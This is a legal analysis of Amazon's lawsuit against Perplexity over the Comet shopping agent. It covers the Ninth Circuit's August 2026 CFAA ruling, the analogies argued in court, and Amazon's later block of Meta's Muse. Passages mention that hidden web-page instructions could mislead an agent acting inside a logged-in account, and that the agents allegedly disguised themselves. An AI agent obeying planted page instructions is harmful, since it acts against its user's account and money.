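Three judges heard the appeal on 11 June. Chris Michel argued for Perplexity and Hagan Scotten for Amazon. Brittain reports in *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law* that the judges asked who "accessed" Amazon, the agent or its user, and whether Perplexity had the intent that the law requires.

Circuit Judge Eric Tung suggested an analogy in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy. John Hinderaker, a district judge from Arizona sitting with the appeals court, said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

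The court may not have to answer Hinderaker's question. Because Amazon sued a company, the court can ask what the people at Perplexity intended when they built the Assistant and kept it running after Amazon objected. Their intent is hard to judge because they made a general tool and did not choose the individual visits. They knew that customers would use it on Amazon, but Apple knows the same about Safari. A judge has to decide whether that knowledge, together with Amazon's refusal of permission, means that they intended to enter Amazon's site.

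Swift reported that the panel also discussed the rule of lenity. The rule would favour Perplexity if the judges found that "access" could reasonably describe either the shopper's conduct or Perplexity's. Riley (2026), in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*, reported that one panelist worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the order under a statute that Congress passed long before AI agents were common. EFF and the ACLU had tried to raise the same concern.

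After the hearing, reporters did not expect Perplexity to win. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) described the panel as sceptical, particularly of the comparison between a request to the Assistant and a search in Safari or Chrome, but also said the judges struggled with both sides' arguments. The panel nonetheless ruled for Perplexity in August.

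### What each analogy implies

The analogies differ on who enters Amazon's computers, and they have different consequences for both the shopper and Perplexity. The table shows how *Power Ventures* would apply to each analogy, assuming that Amazon has clearly refused access.

| Analogy | Who enters | Perplexity | The shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A browser | The shopper | Not liable, whatever Amazon has written to it | Is in a permitted account, perhaps in breach of Amazon's terms |
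| A personal shopper | The helper, on the customer's behalf | Probably liable, if the helper counts as Perplexity | May have helped an excluded visitor to enter |
| Someone holding the user's key | Perplexity | Probably liable | May have helped an excluded visitor to enter |
| The sender of a mail bomb | Perplexity, through the shopper's computer | Probably liable | An unwitting carrier |

The browser comparison works well for the connection to Amazon, the login and some automation. Browsers have long filled in forms with a saved name and address, and nobody thinks this means the browser's maker has visited the shop. But with autofill the user picks the form and checks the result, whereas the Assistant decides which form comes next. The comparison would be more convincing if the AI model ran on the shopper's own machine, although Amazon would see the same requests.

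Perplexity told the judges that its AI acts as the user's agent, which suggests a personal shopper. The description is appealing because people are normally allowed to send someone else to shop for them, but it is legally risky for Perplexity. A human helper who walks into a shop has entered it, and the shopkeeper can turn the helper away even though the customer sent them. Perplexity therefore needed the Assistant to be a mere tool when the judges asked about access, and closer to a representative when they asked about permission. Lawyers may argue in the alternative like this, but the two descriptions don't support each other.

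The mail bomb analogy doesn't fit the facts because the shopper, unlike a postman who doesn't know what is in the parcel, knows exactly what the Assistant has been told to do. Its advantage over the other analogies that favour Amazon is that it doesn't make Amazon's customers accomplices.

Tung's key analogy comes closest to *Power Ventures*, and it would probably have decided the case for Amazon if it had matched the technology. But on the record before the court, the shopper doesn't hand over a key, because the password and the cookie that keeps the account open both stay on the shopper's device. A closer analogy is a customer who unlocks the door with their own key, sends in their own machine and lets Perplexity steer it from outside.

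Whether steering from outside counts as access depends on the statute. The Supreme Court has read "access" in the CFAA to mean entering, and it is at least doubtful that someone who stays outside has entered. California's definition is broader and includes instructing a computer, which describes remote steering much better. EFF acknowledged in a footnote that this definition governs Amazon's state claim but did not explain why Perplexity's conduct falls outside it.

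## The August 2026 ruling that the shopper, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon

The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on 4 August 2026, less than eight weeks after the hearing. Judge Milan Smith wrote the 21-page opinion for the panel, which also included Tung and Hinderaker. The judges vacated Chesney's order because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed a computer, an element of its federal claim. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

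Appeals judges review a preliminary injunction for abuse of discretion, which favours the trial judge. They check whether the trial judge used the correct legal rule, and then whether the way it was applied was illogical, implausible or unsupported by the record. Smith did not dispute Chesney's account of how the Assistant worked, but he thought she was wrong to conclude from it that Perplexity was the one accessing customers' accounts.

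### Why the shopper is the one who enters

Smith first found that Perplexity "does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers", as both companies' descriptions supported. He then considered whether Perplexity had still accessed Amazon through the Assistant.

To decide that, he looked at the wording of the CFAA, which applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. He took "whoever" to mean a person, citing the firearms chapter of the federal criminal code, which defines the term to include companies as well as individuals. On his reading, Perplexity can break this law but the Assistant cannot, because it is a tool, "however advanced" it is.

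That point settles little by itself, because Amazon had sued Perplexity, not the Assistant, and someone who uses a tool to gain access has still gained access. It does rule out holding Perplexity liable for access by the Assistant, as an employer is liable for an employee's acts. The panel then had to decide whether the shopper or Perplexity was using the Assistant to access Amazon.

The ruling did not discuss whether the shopper and Perplexity could both be accessing Amazon. In the spam part of *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit had held that Power, its users and Facebook all "initiated" the same messages. The spam law expressly allows for more than one initiator. The CFAA has no equivalent sentence about access, but the provision Amazon relied on does not limit access to one person at a time.

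The judges looked to *Van Buren v. United States* for the meaning of "access". Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database for money, which his department's policy forbade. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database whatever his reason. It described authorization as gates that are either up or down, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). As part of that reasoning, the Court defined access as entry.

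Both sides in *Van Buren* agreed that the sergeant had accessed the database, as the lawyer Zefang (Jeff) Wu noted in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary for a Harvard law and technology journal. The justices therefore had no reason to consider someone who controls another person's computer remotely. Their definition of access helps Perplexity, since "entering" suggests going in oneself, but it doesn't settle whether the shopper or Perplexity accesses Amazon.

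Smith concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not entered them through the Assistant. Perplexity may receive screenshots and send back instructions, but those activities "by themselves" do not amount to entry.

Most of the case depends on this last step, which the opinion explains only briefly. Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant and that the Assistant, unlike Safari, acts autonomously. The panel did not say how much control over the Assistant would have made Perplexity the one accessing Amazon.

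Ropes & Gray's description of the traffic's route as dispositive is slightly too simple, because the judges also asked about access through the Assistant. They left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant "in such a way as to gain entry".

### How the panel distinguished *Power Ventures*

A three-judge panel cannot overrule an earlier panel's published decision, so the judges had to explain why *Power Ventures* did not control the outcome. Smith wrote that the cases differed "in several respects", but he developed only one, which was that the 2016 judges had assumed access and focused their analysis on authorization. He conceded that their description implied Power had accessed Facebook's servers.

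Cooley found a more concrete difference in the technology, since Power's own systems had acted on Facebook directly. The earlier case's facts support this. Power got around Facebook's block by switching IP addresses, which would have made little sense if the traffic had come only from users' homes.

Amazon might have been helped by a sentence in the Ninth Circuit's 2016 opinion, which says that once a computer's owner has withdrawn permission, "the enlisting of a third party to aid in access" does not excuse liability. Amazon could describe the shopper as that third party. The 2026 panel did not discuss the sentence, but Perplexity has a good argument that it doesn't apply. It describes a company that wants to get in and recruits someone to help, whereas here the shopper wants to get in and uses Perplexity's software to do it.

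*Power Ventures* remains binding on permission. According to Wu, the panel confined it to the authorization element, which a court reaches only after the plaintiff has shown that the AI company accessed something. If Amazon could show access, it could still argue that its letter overrode its customers' consent.

### The BrandTotal case

Perplexity's best precedent on access was *Meta v. BrandTotal*. BrandTotal advised companies on how their own and their competitors' ads appeared on social media. It gave volunteers gift cards for installing UpVoice, a browser extension that reported the ads they saw on sites such as Facebook. In October 2020, Meta withdrew BrandTotal's permission to use its platforms and sued.

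The magistrate judge, Spero (2022), in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. BrandTotal Ltd. et al*, considered several ways in which BrandTotal had gathered data:

- The 2021 version of UpVoice recorded information that Facebook had already sent to the user during ordinary browsing. Spero held that this was not access to Meta's computers.
- Older BrandTotal products made a logged-in user's browser or phone request further information from Facebook or Instagram. Spero held that this was unauthorized access after Meta had withdrawn permission.
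- BrandTotal also entered restricted pages directly, with accounts that it had bought or created and called "Muppets". That was unauthorized access too.
- A contractor visited pages that BrandTotal had chosen, logged in to the contractor's own account, while an extension recorded them. Spero refused to rule that this broke the CFAA.

Perplexity relied on the ruling about the 2021 extension. Amazon replied that UpVoice was passive, while the Assistant navigates Amazon's store. Smith partly agreed with Amazon, writing that the Assistant "appears to do more than passive data collection", so he treated neither *BrandTotal* nor *Power Ventures* as a perfect match.

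The older BrandTotal products are a closer match to the Assistant than the extension the panel discussed. They worked inside the user's logged-in session, with the user's consent, and sent requests the user had not made by hand. Spero described this as "hijacking" the session and found it "materially indistinguishable" from *Power Ventures*. The panel did not mention that part of his decision. It was free to disagree with a lower court, but its reasoning would have been clearer if it had explained why it attributed the Assistant's requests to the shopper when Spero had attributed BrandTotal's to BrandTotal.

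A plausible explanation is that BrandTotal's software requested data that BrandTotal wanted for its corporate clients, while the Assistant requests the pages it needs to buy what the shopper asked for. But this distinction depends on whose purpose the software serves, and the traffic takes the same route in both cases.

Spero discussed an earlier case in which a woman used her valid login to open a company database, then handed her computer to someone without permission, who ran searches. The judge in that case held that the person at the keyboard had accessed the database. By contrast, Spero reasoned that someone who only asks an authorized person to fetch information has not accessed anything.

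The Assistant falls between the two. The shopper logs in and gives the task, Perplexity's servers choose the steps, and a program on the shopper's machine carries them out. Perplexity resembles someone asking for information if the program is acting for the shopper, but is closer to the person at the keyboard if Perplexity is operating the program remotely. The panel's choice of the first view is defensible, but it rests more on a judgement about control than on the dictionary meaning of "whoever".

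### The rule of lenity and the risk to shoppers

Smith wrote that the rule of lenity reinforced the panel's conclusion. The rule, which resolves doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, applies only if the law is truly ambiguous. Smith did not say outright that "accesses" is ambiguous, but he wrote that even if Amazon's reading was reasonable, it would be a novel interpretation far from the law's purpose of preventing hacking.

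McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the panel's use of lenity and complained that courts enforcing the CFAA always seem to forget it. Lenity was a supporting argument, since the panel had already decided that the shopper was the one accessing Amazon.

Lenity exists partly to give people fair warning of what is criminal. Amazon had repeatedly told Perplexity to stay out, but it could not tell Perplexity whether the law treats guiding a customer's browser as entering the website, which no appeals court had yet decided. Amazon's demands still seem to weaken Perplexity's claim to lenity. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit dismissed concerns about overreach because the defendant had been told to stay out, and it contrasted an individual letter with the "permission skirmishes" of ordinary internet users.

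The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make shoppers accomplices. A person who knowingly helps someone else commit a federal crime can be guilty of aiding and abetting it, and people who agree to commit one can be guilty of conspiracy. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for using Comet on Amazon.

The danger to most shoppers was probably small, since a prosecutor would have to show that they knew what they were helping with, and few would have known about Amazon's letters. But the worry is still a sound reason to read the law narrowly, because a customer who had followed the lawsuit in the news would have known and might still have seen nothing wrong in asking software to buy batteries.

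### Why the California claim failed too

Amazon argued that California's CDAFA was more favorable to its case than the federal law because the state law defines access more broadly, has simpler rules on permission and doesn't require the defendant to obtain information. Smith accepted that "access" might be broader under the CDAFA but held that this made no difference, because the law still applies to the person who accesses a computer or causes the access, and that person was the user.

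This is the weakest part of the opinion. The phrase "causes to be accessed" seems to cover people who act through someone or something else. The shopper causes the Assistant's visit to Amazon, but Perplexity's instructions arguably do too, because they determine which links the Assistant follows and which buttons it presses. Smith did not explain why the shopper and Perplexity could not both be causes.

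The panel had some support for treating the two claims alike. District judges had often written that such claims succeed or fail together, and Spero followed that practice in *BrandTotal*. But the companies in that case seemed to agree on the point, whereas Amazon contested it.

California's own courts may also read the law differently. Discussing another issue, Spero noted that federal judges follow the Ninth Circuit's view of state law only until California's courts indicate that it is wrong. The federal part of the ruling is more secure because only the Supreme Court, a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit or Congress could change it.

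### Harm, hardship and the public interest

Perplexity had complained that Chesney treated her finding of a probable violation as satisfying the other tests. Smith agreed only in part, writing that Chesney had discussed each test, although much of her analysis assumed a CFAA violation. He allowed that a probable violation might be enough to establish irreparable harm. But Amazon had not shown a probable violation, so it needed other evidence of harm, and the panel found that evidence weak.

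To show that the Assistant worsened the shopping experience, Amazon relied on declarations that it "may not" choose the best price, delivery method or product. Smith considered this harm more abstract than that in a 2001 case, in which US customs had detained goods that an importer had already promised to new customers with large orders. The damage to goodwill in that case was obvious because those customers would not receive what they had ordered.

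He also found it unclear how far users would hold the Assistant responsible, given that they had chosen to use it. That doesn't fully address Amazon's fear that customers would blame Amazon. Still, a customer who switched the Assistant on knows that someone other than Amazon chose the product.

Smith was not much more persuaded by Amazon's security evidence. According to Perplexity, Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the risks that researchers had reported. Only one of the risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. Smith accepted that the declaration gave Amazon some support, but thought Perplexity's claimed security improvements at least partly countered it. That was fairly generous to Perplexity, since Brave's retests in 2025 had twice found its fixes incomplete. Smith's finding concerns the strength of Amazon's evidence and does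 not establish that Comet is safe.

The panel held that the order would cause Perplexity hardship by needlessly stopping it from fully operating a product on which it had spent large sums. It also held that the order would harm the public interest by reducing consumer choice and limiting a new technology. Perplexity had made both arguments to Chesney, who rejected them because she thought its conduct was probably illegal. The appeals judges thought the conduct was probably legal, which is largely why they accepted the arguments.

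Both courts' answers therefore followed from their views of who was accessing Amazon. The panel had more reason to let that view decide the matter, because a plaintiff that is unlikely to win normally cannot get an injunction, whatever the result of the other tests. The Ninth Circuit does allow an injunction for a plaintiff that raises only "serious questions" on the merits if the balance of hardship tips sharply in its favour. Amazon couldn't meet that standard either, because the balance favoured Perplexity.

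### The limits of the ruling

Smith wrote that the panel was not creating a new set of rules for AI agents. The ruling covers access under the anti-hacking laws, as applied to the Assistant's use of Amazon on the record before the court. It does not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law (civil wrongs such as trespass). Smith added that the legal understanding of AI agents would change with the technology.

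The panel also left most of the CFAA claim undecided. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) listed authorization and the $5,000 loss requirement among the questions the panel did not decide. Perplexity could contest both if Amazon produced better evidence of access.

The dispute over loss is harder for Amazon than Chesney's short discussion suggested. In a footnote in *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit had read *Van Buren* as requiring technological harm. Spero declined to read the footnote as excluding investigation costs, since *hiQ* had not addressed *Power Ventures*, which counted them. But he still refused to give Meta judgment on its CFAA claim before trial. Meta had put its investigation costs at $98,784, and much of what it investigated turned out to be lawful. Amazon could face the same problem if its engineers spent some of their time on the Assistant's use of public pages.

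Before the ruling, Kerr had also asked whether an account on a shopping site is really a "gate". In *Power Ventures*, the users' logins led to private messages, but many shops ask customers to create accounts mainly to track them, target ads or calculate delivery charges. If such a login doesn't mark off a private space, a website's objection might not make the visit unauthorized. The argument is more promising for a simple customer profile than for Amazon's pages of past orders and saved payment details, which most people would consider private.

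### Four designs compared

How the ruling affects other products depends largely on how they connect to a website. The table compares three designs that courts have considered and a fourth in which the agent's browser runs on its maker's computers.

| Design | Who contacts the website | What the software does there | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures' service | Power, from its own computers | Posts promotions through users' accounts | Power was liable after Facebook's letter |
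| BrandTotal's UpVoice 2021 | The user's browser | Records ads the user has already received | A magistrate judge found no access by BrandTotal |
| Comet's Assistant | The user's browser | Opens pages and presses buttons, as Perplexity's servers instruct | The shopper accesses Amazon, on the early record |
| An agent with a browser in its maker's cloud | The maker's computers | Opens pages and presses buttons in a remote browser | **Undecided.** The ruling gives the maker less protection |

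In July 2025, OpenAI described its ChatGPT agent as using "its own virtual computer", which Wu quoted as evidence that agents are moving off users' machines. When a shopper asks Comet to buy a 12-pack, Amazon's servers communicate with the shopper's laptop. A cloud agent like OpenAI's could follow the same instruction and buy the same goods, but Amazon's servers would then communicate with a machine in the agent maker's data centre, which would normally also hold the cookie that keeps the shopper logged in.

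The maker of the cloud agent could still use part of the panel's reasoning, because its agent is no more a person than the Assistant is. Someone who rents a remote computer and shops on it by hand is plainly the one shopping, even though the request comes from the rental company's building. But a website could respond that the maker's own computer had entered its system, as Power's had. If a court agreed, the website's written objection would probably settle whether the maker had permission under *Power Ventures*.

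Cooley warned that agents carry a greater risk if they don't use the customer's computer as a relay, and Wilson Sonsini advised AI companies to avoid connecting directly to other companies' websites. Following that advice lets customers keep their passwords and cookies on their own devices, but it doesn't address Amazon's complaints that the Assistant chooses badly or hides what it is.

### The case against a rule based on location

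Wu argued that where an agent communicates from is not a durable test, because companies can move the software without changing what it does. The objection is strong. Educated Guesswork had already pointed out that the route of the traffic is weak evidence of who directs it, and a shopper may not know which machine is doing the work.

Wu proposed asking whose errand the agent is running. Courts would presume that an agent carrying out a user's task has the user's permission to enter, wherever the agent runs. The website could overcome the presumption by showing that the company behind the agent had used a particular visit for its own ends. The idea comes from the law of agency, under which an employer is liable for what a servant does on the employer's business but not on a "frolic" of his own.

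On the existing record, Wu thought Perplexity would pass, because Chesney herself had found that it received account information to carry out users' tasks. Perplexity had allegedly disguised the Assistant, but Wu did not think this changed the result, because Amazon's barrier targeted the customer's choice of software and the customer's login remained valid.

The test explains the older cases better than how the traffic was routed. BrandTotal's older products ran on users' devices but collected data for BrandTotal's business, and Power's campaign advertised Power. Both companies used their users' accounts for their own projects, while the Assistant buys what the shopper wants.

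It would also be harder to apply. A website's operator can see where a request comes from, but not the instruction the user gave. Wu answered that the operator can examine the requests it receives and get the rest through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. The operator would then have to sue before learning the facts, which is expensive for both companies. Errands can also have mixed purposes. If Perplexity finished a purchase and kept the screenshots to improve its software, a court would have to decide whether that use was part of the service or a separate project.

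Wu's presumption is also hard to reconcile with *Power Ventures*. Power's users had agreed to share the promotion, some hoping to win $100, so Power could have claimed to be acting for them too. The 2016 judges did not ask whom Power was acting for, because Facebook's refusal was enough to make its access unauthorized. A three-judge panel that wanted to adopt Wu's test would have to explain why that holding did not apply.

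### Goldman's "invisible line"

Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's post, added that the opinion invites courts to examine exactly what an agent's maker does to help its users. At some "undefined and currently invisible line", he wrote, the law treats the maker as the one acting. He expected this to produce inconsistent decisions and high legal costs.

The criticism is fair, because the panel held that screenshots and instructions were not enough by themselves to make Perplexity the one accessing Amazon, but gave no example of what would be. A court might consider whether the company's servers can send commands unrelated to the user's request, or whether the company wrote an update to defeat one website's barrier. The August 2025 release of Comet could matter to the second question. The panel mentioned the dispute over Perplexity's response to the block only in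 a footnote and drew no conclusion from it.

Goldman compared the problem with the *Cablevision* case in copyright law. Cablevision, a cable company, offered a video recorder that customers controlled from home, with the recordings stored on the company's equipment. The court held in 2008 that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the record button.

The comparison helps Perplexity and also undercuts a rule based on location. Cablevision's own machines made and stored the recordings, but the customer was still the one copying. By the same reasoning, a shopper might be the one who accesses Amazon through a cloud agent. However, a recorder carries out a complete instruction to save a particular programme. A shopper who asks for "a 12-pack" leaves the Assistant to choose the page, and perhaps the product, so the shopper's request determines less of what happens next.

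Goldman's other example favours Amazon. In 2007 Ticketmaster sued RMG. The facts are murky, but as Goldman understands them, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets and sent their requests through many IP addresses linked to it, which made them harder to block. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman asked whether the Perplexity ruling implies that Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers, or whether Amazon should win against Perplexity on other grounds.

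The cases can be reconciled because RMG put its own network between its customers and Ticketmaster, while Perplexity leaves the connection to the shopper's browser. This distinction again emphasizes the route of the traffic. If a court focused instead on who was helping to get past a website's defences, Perplexity's position would be weaker.

### What the ruling means for shoppers

If the shopper is the one accessing Amazon, Amazon might sue the shopper instead. Goldman asked whether it could do so under the anti-hacking laws. The panel had worried that Amazon's theory would make Perplexity's users accomplices, but under the panel's own ruling, they are the only people accessing Amazon's computers.

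An anti-hacking claim against an ordinary customer would still be weak. The customer has a valid account and is allowed to view its contents. Under *Power Ventures*, breaking a website's terms is not enough by itself to establish liability. Amazon would have a better argument if it had written to a particular customer and withdrawn permission to use the account at all.

The law is somewhat uncertain between those two situations. The 2016 judges noted that a website might automatically revoke permission from anyone who breaks its terms, but left that problem for another case. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court also declined to decide whether only technical barriers limit authorization or whether contracts and policies can too, as the Congressional Research Service explained. The 2026 panel had no reason to resolve either point, because no customer was a defendant.

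The more realistic risk comes from Amazon's contract with its customers. Smith wrote in a footnote that the ruling "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through its terms of service for users. Amazon can close the accounts of customers who break those terms, though Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had closed anyone's account for using the Assistant.

Goldman saw a policy problem whichever way the law goes. If websites could enforce any condition they write, people would have to check every site's rules before visiting it with ordinary software. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and companies need some legal power to keep out visitors who would harm their servers. Goldman expected companies to claim more of that power than they need.

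## Amazon's moves after losing the appeal, September to December 2026

### The request for a rehearing

On 18 August, Amazon made its first attempt to overturn the August ruling by asking the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case en banc. In that court, en banc cases go before 11 judges, who can overrule a three-judge panel. Amazon wrote that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. It also called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported.

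Amazon's main argument was that Perplexity makes all the decisions when a shopper tells the Assistant to "order paper towels" without mentioning Amazon. Perplexity's "reasoning layer" then directs the Assistant to enter Amazon's store, present the shopper's stored credentials and click through the secured pages. Amazon wrote that such a user "never chose to visit the Amazon store".

This argument is better than the mail bomb analogy because it addresses control, which the panel had discussed only briefly. If the shopper didn't pick the shop, it is harder to say that the shopper entered Amazon with the Assistant's help. But the shopper had logged in to Amazon at some point, and someone who asks a friend to pick up paper towels has usually accepted that the friend will choose where to go. The argument also fails when the shopper tells the Assistant to buy the towels from Amazon. If the wording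 of the request decided who had accessed Amazon, identical traffic would be lawful in one case and possibly criminal in the other.

Amazon also argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review, and that its opinion should not "occupy the field" when there is so little case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026). Appeals judges must largely accept a trial judge's findings of fact, but they decide for themselves what a statute means. Chesney had found that Perplexity "accesses" customers' accounts, and if that was a finding of fact, the panel had to largely accept it. It looks more like a conclusion about what "access" means, since the companies largely agreed on what the software did.

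The Software & Information Industry Association, which had supported Amazon in the spring, filed a brief in favour of a rehearing. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the association wrote that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an AI agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, and that the panel had failed to credit evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant. Goldman, who was not on Amazon's side, had made a similar complaint about uncertainty.

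The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request for a rehearing on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The refusal left the panel's opinion binding on federal trial judges in nine western states, including California and Amazon's home state of Washington. It doesn't mean that the court's other judges agree with the panel, because they grant such rehearings rarely, and mainly to resolve conflicts between decisions or settle exceptionally important questions.

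### The amended complaint

Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September. Constantin reported that it relied on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit with a statement that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

The accusation would add little to a contract claim, so it was probably meant to revive the anti-hacking claims. Amazon has good reason to challenge the facts. When an appeals court rules on a preliminary injunction, its conclusions on pure questions of law normally bind the trial judge for the rest of the case, but its view of the facts can change as the parties produce more evidence. Chesney therefore could not simply reject the panel's reading of "access", but she could find that it doesn't fit what Perplexity's machines did.

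The allegation matters because the August ruling rested partly on Perplexity's argument, as Wilson Sonsini summarised it, that no Perplexity computer ever accessed Amazon's servers. The new evidence could affect the case differently depending on what it contains. The table sets out some possibilities, not a list of Amazon's allegations.

| What Perplexity's servers might show | Likely effect on the anti-hacking claims |
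|---|---|
| Perplexity's machines opened customers' private account pages on Amazon directly | Would remove the factual basis of the August ruling and bring the case close to *Power Ventures* |
| They contacted only Amazon's public product pages | Would contradict a broad denial of contact, but *hiQ* makes a claim over public pages weak |
| They sent the Assistant commands that the shopper's task did not call for | Would support the argument that Perplexity controlled the Assistant enough to gain entry |
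| They kept screenshots for longer than Perplexity said, or used them for other purposes | Would damage Perplexity's credibility and strengthen the claims of harm, but would not show access |

Evidence that Perplexity's hosts contacted private pages directly would help Amazon most, but it would be surprising, because Amazon's own expert had conceded that no direct requests came from those hosts, and Amazon can inspect the traffic that reaches its servers. Amazon would have to explain why it had missed the requests. They might, for instance, have come from addresses it had not linked to Perplexity. Evidence of closer control would help less but would be easier to reconcile with the expert's concession.

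No reply from Perplexity to the accusation had been reported by early December. In March it told the Ninth Circuit that users were responsible for "the only relevant access" to Amazon's servers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The word "relevant" may matter because it allows for contact unrelated to the Assistant, such as visits by a crawler that collects pages for Perplexity's search engine. The broader claim that no Perplexity computer ever accessed Amazon's servers rules out such contact.

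The amended complaint did not restore the injunction. To get another one, Amazon would have to file a new motion, support it with evidence and show irreparable harm. Its evidence of harm would have to be stronger than the declarations that the Assistant "may not" choose the best price.

### The block on Meta's Muse

Amazon had meanwhile begun to act against Meta, a much larger company than Perplexity, without going to court. Meta introduced Muse in September 2026 as an AI agent for everyday tasks such as sending emails and booking flights and restaurants. Kitson (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent* that Muse can connect directly to services including Gmail, Ticketmaster and Shopify. It can also complete purchases when the user authorizes them.

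Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from Meta's AI assistant, Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon then began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported the block that night. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that continued access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

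Amazon's public statement closely followed the one it had made about Perplexity in November 2025, including the comparisons with food-delivery apps and online travel agencies. Constantin noted that its specific objections were narrower:

- Meta had never told Amazon that Muse would enter the store.
- Muse did not identify itself while browsing.
- It appeared to capture and store customers' credentials.
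- It scraped account data and bypassed the personalised parts of Amazon's pages.

Amazon had asked Meta to take Amazon out of Muse altogether. As with Perplexity, there is little reason to think that identifying the agent with an honest user-agent string would have satisfied Amazon.

When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and the user's login details go into secure storage that the AI model can use but not read. TechSpot thought Amazon's account partly contradicted Meta's.

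The two accounts are compatible, because Meta was describing what the AI model can see, while Amazon objected to what the system around the model stores. Hidden instructions on a web page can't trick a model into revealing a password it has never seen. But the password could still be exposed in a breach of Meta's storage, and a misled agent could still act in an account once it has logged in. Comet avoids the storage problem by leaving the Amazon password on the shopper's device.

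Meta runs the agent in its own cloud, and the August ruling gives less protection to an agent that contacts websites from its maker's computers. Amazon had also told Meta that it did not want Muse in its store. Amazon therefore seems to have a stronger anti-hacking claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity, although no appeals court has ruled on a cloud agent.

Amazon may have preferred a block because it was faster and cheaper than a lawsuit. Constantin also pointed out that the two companies are business partners. The immediate stakes were small, since consumers still use agents mostly to research products and then decide for themselves what to buy. Kitson thought blocking outside agents was unlikely to affect Amazon's total sales much.

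### What a block can do without a court order

A website can block an agent without having to prove access, loss or irreparable harm. The block takes effect at once and can apply to every customer. In TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon*, the writer asked ChatGPT's agent to buy dental chews for a puppy, but the agent couldn't do anything on Amazon.

Blocking works only if the website can recognise the agent. This is easier with a cloud agent, because its requests usually come from data-centre IP ranges that the website can link to the company, whatever the user-agent string contains. Amazon blocked Muse in the month it launched even though, by Amazon's account, Muse did not identify itself. Comet's requests come from the shopper's home or phone, so Amazon has to rely on subtler traits, and blocking too broadly would shut out customers shopping by hand.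 In August 2025, Amazon's barrier against the Assistant lasted less than a day.

The CFAA would have given Amazon a legal remedy against a company that got past its block. Since the August ruling, Amazon can't easily use that law against an agent that works through the shopper's own browser. Amazon can put up a new block, but Perplexity can update Comet again, and each round takes more of Amazon's engineering time.

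Amazon can also act against the customer's account. Its notice to Muse users cites their contract, and the panel had noted in August that its ruling left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms. Amazon could suspend a customer who ignores repeated notices. That would pressure the customer without a lawsuit, but Amazon would lose a buyer, possibly one who pays for Prime. Amazon can discourage people from using an agent while losing much less by showing a notice on the screen.

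### Contract claims and who agreed to the terms

A website can lose the argument about hacking and still win the case, as LinkedIn did in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ sold employers analyses of their workforces, based on data copied from public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017, and hiQ sued to keep its access. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the hacking question in 2019 and again in April 2022.

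The case then went back to the trial judge, who ruled in November 2022 that LinkedIn's User Agreement prohibited hiQ's scraping and its contractors' use of fake accounts. The following month hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against scraping LinkedIn. It also accepted liability under the anti-hacking laws for the use of fake accounts to open password-protected pages.

Amazon lacks two advantages that LinkedIn had against hiQ. hiQ had itself agreed to LinkedIn's terms, while Perplexity had never accepted Amazon's terms in connection with Comet. hiQ also had little business left to defend by 2022, while Perplexity has the money to fight. The hiQ judgment was a settlement between the two companies, so it sets no precedent on the legal questions.

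In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), the case about software for ticket brokers, Ticketmaster won a preliminary injunction partly because the judge thought RMG had probably broken the website's terms of use. RMG had never signed those terms, but it had used the site, which told visitors that using it meant consenting to them.

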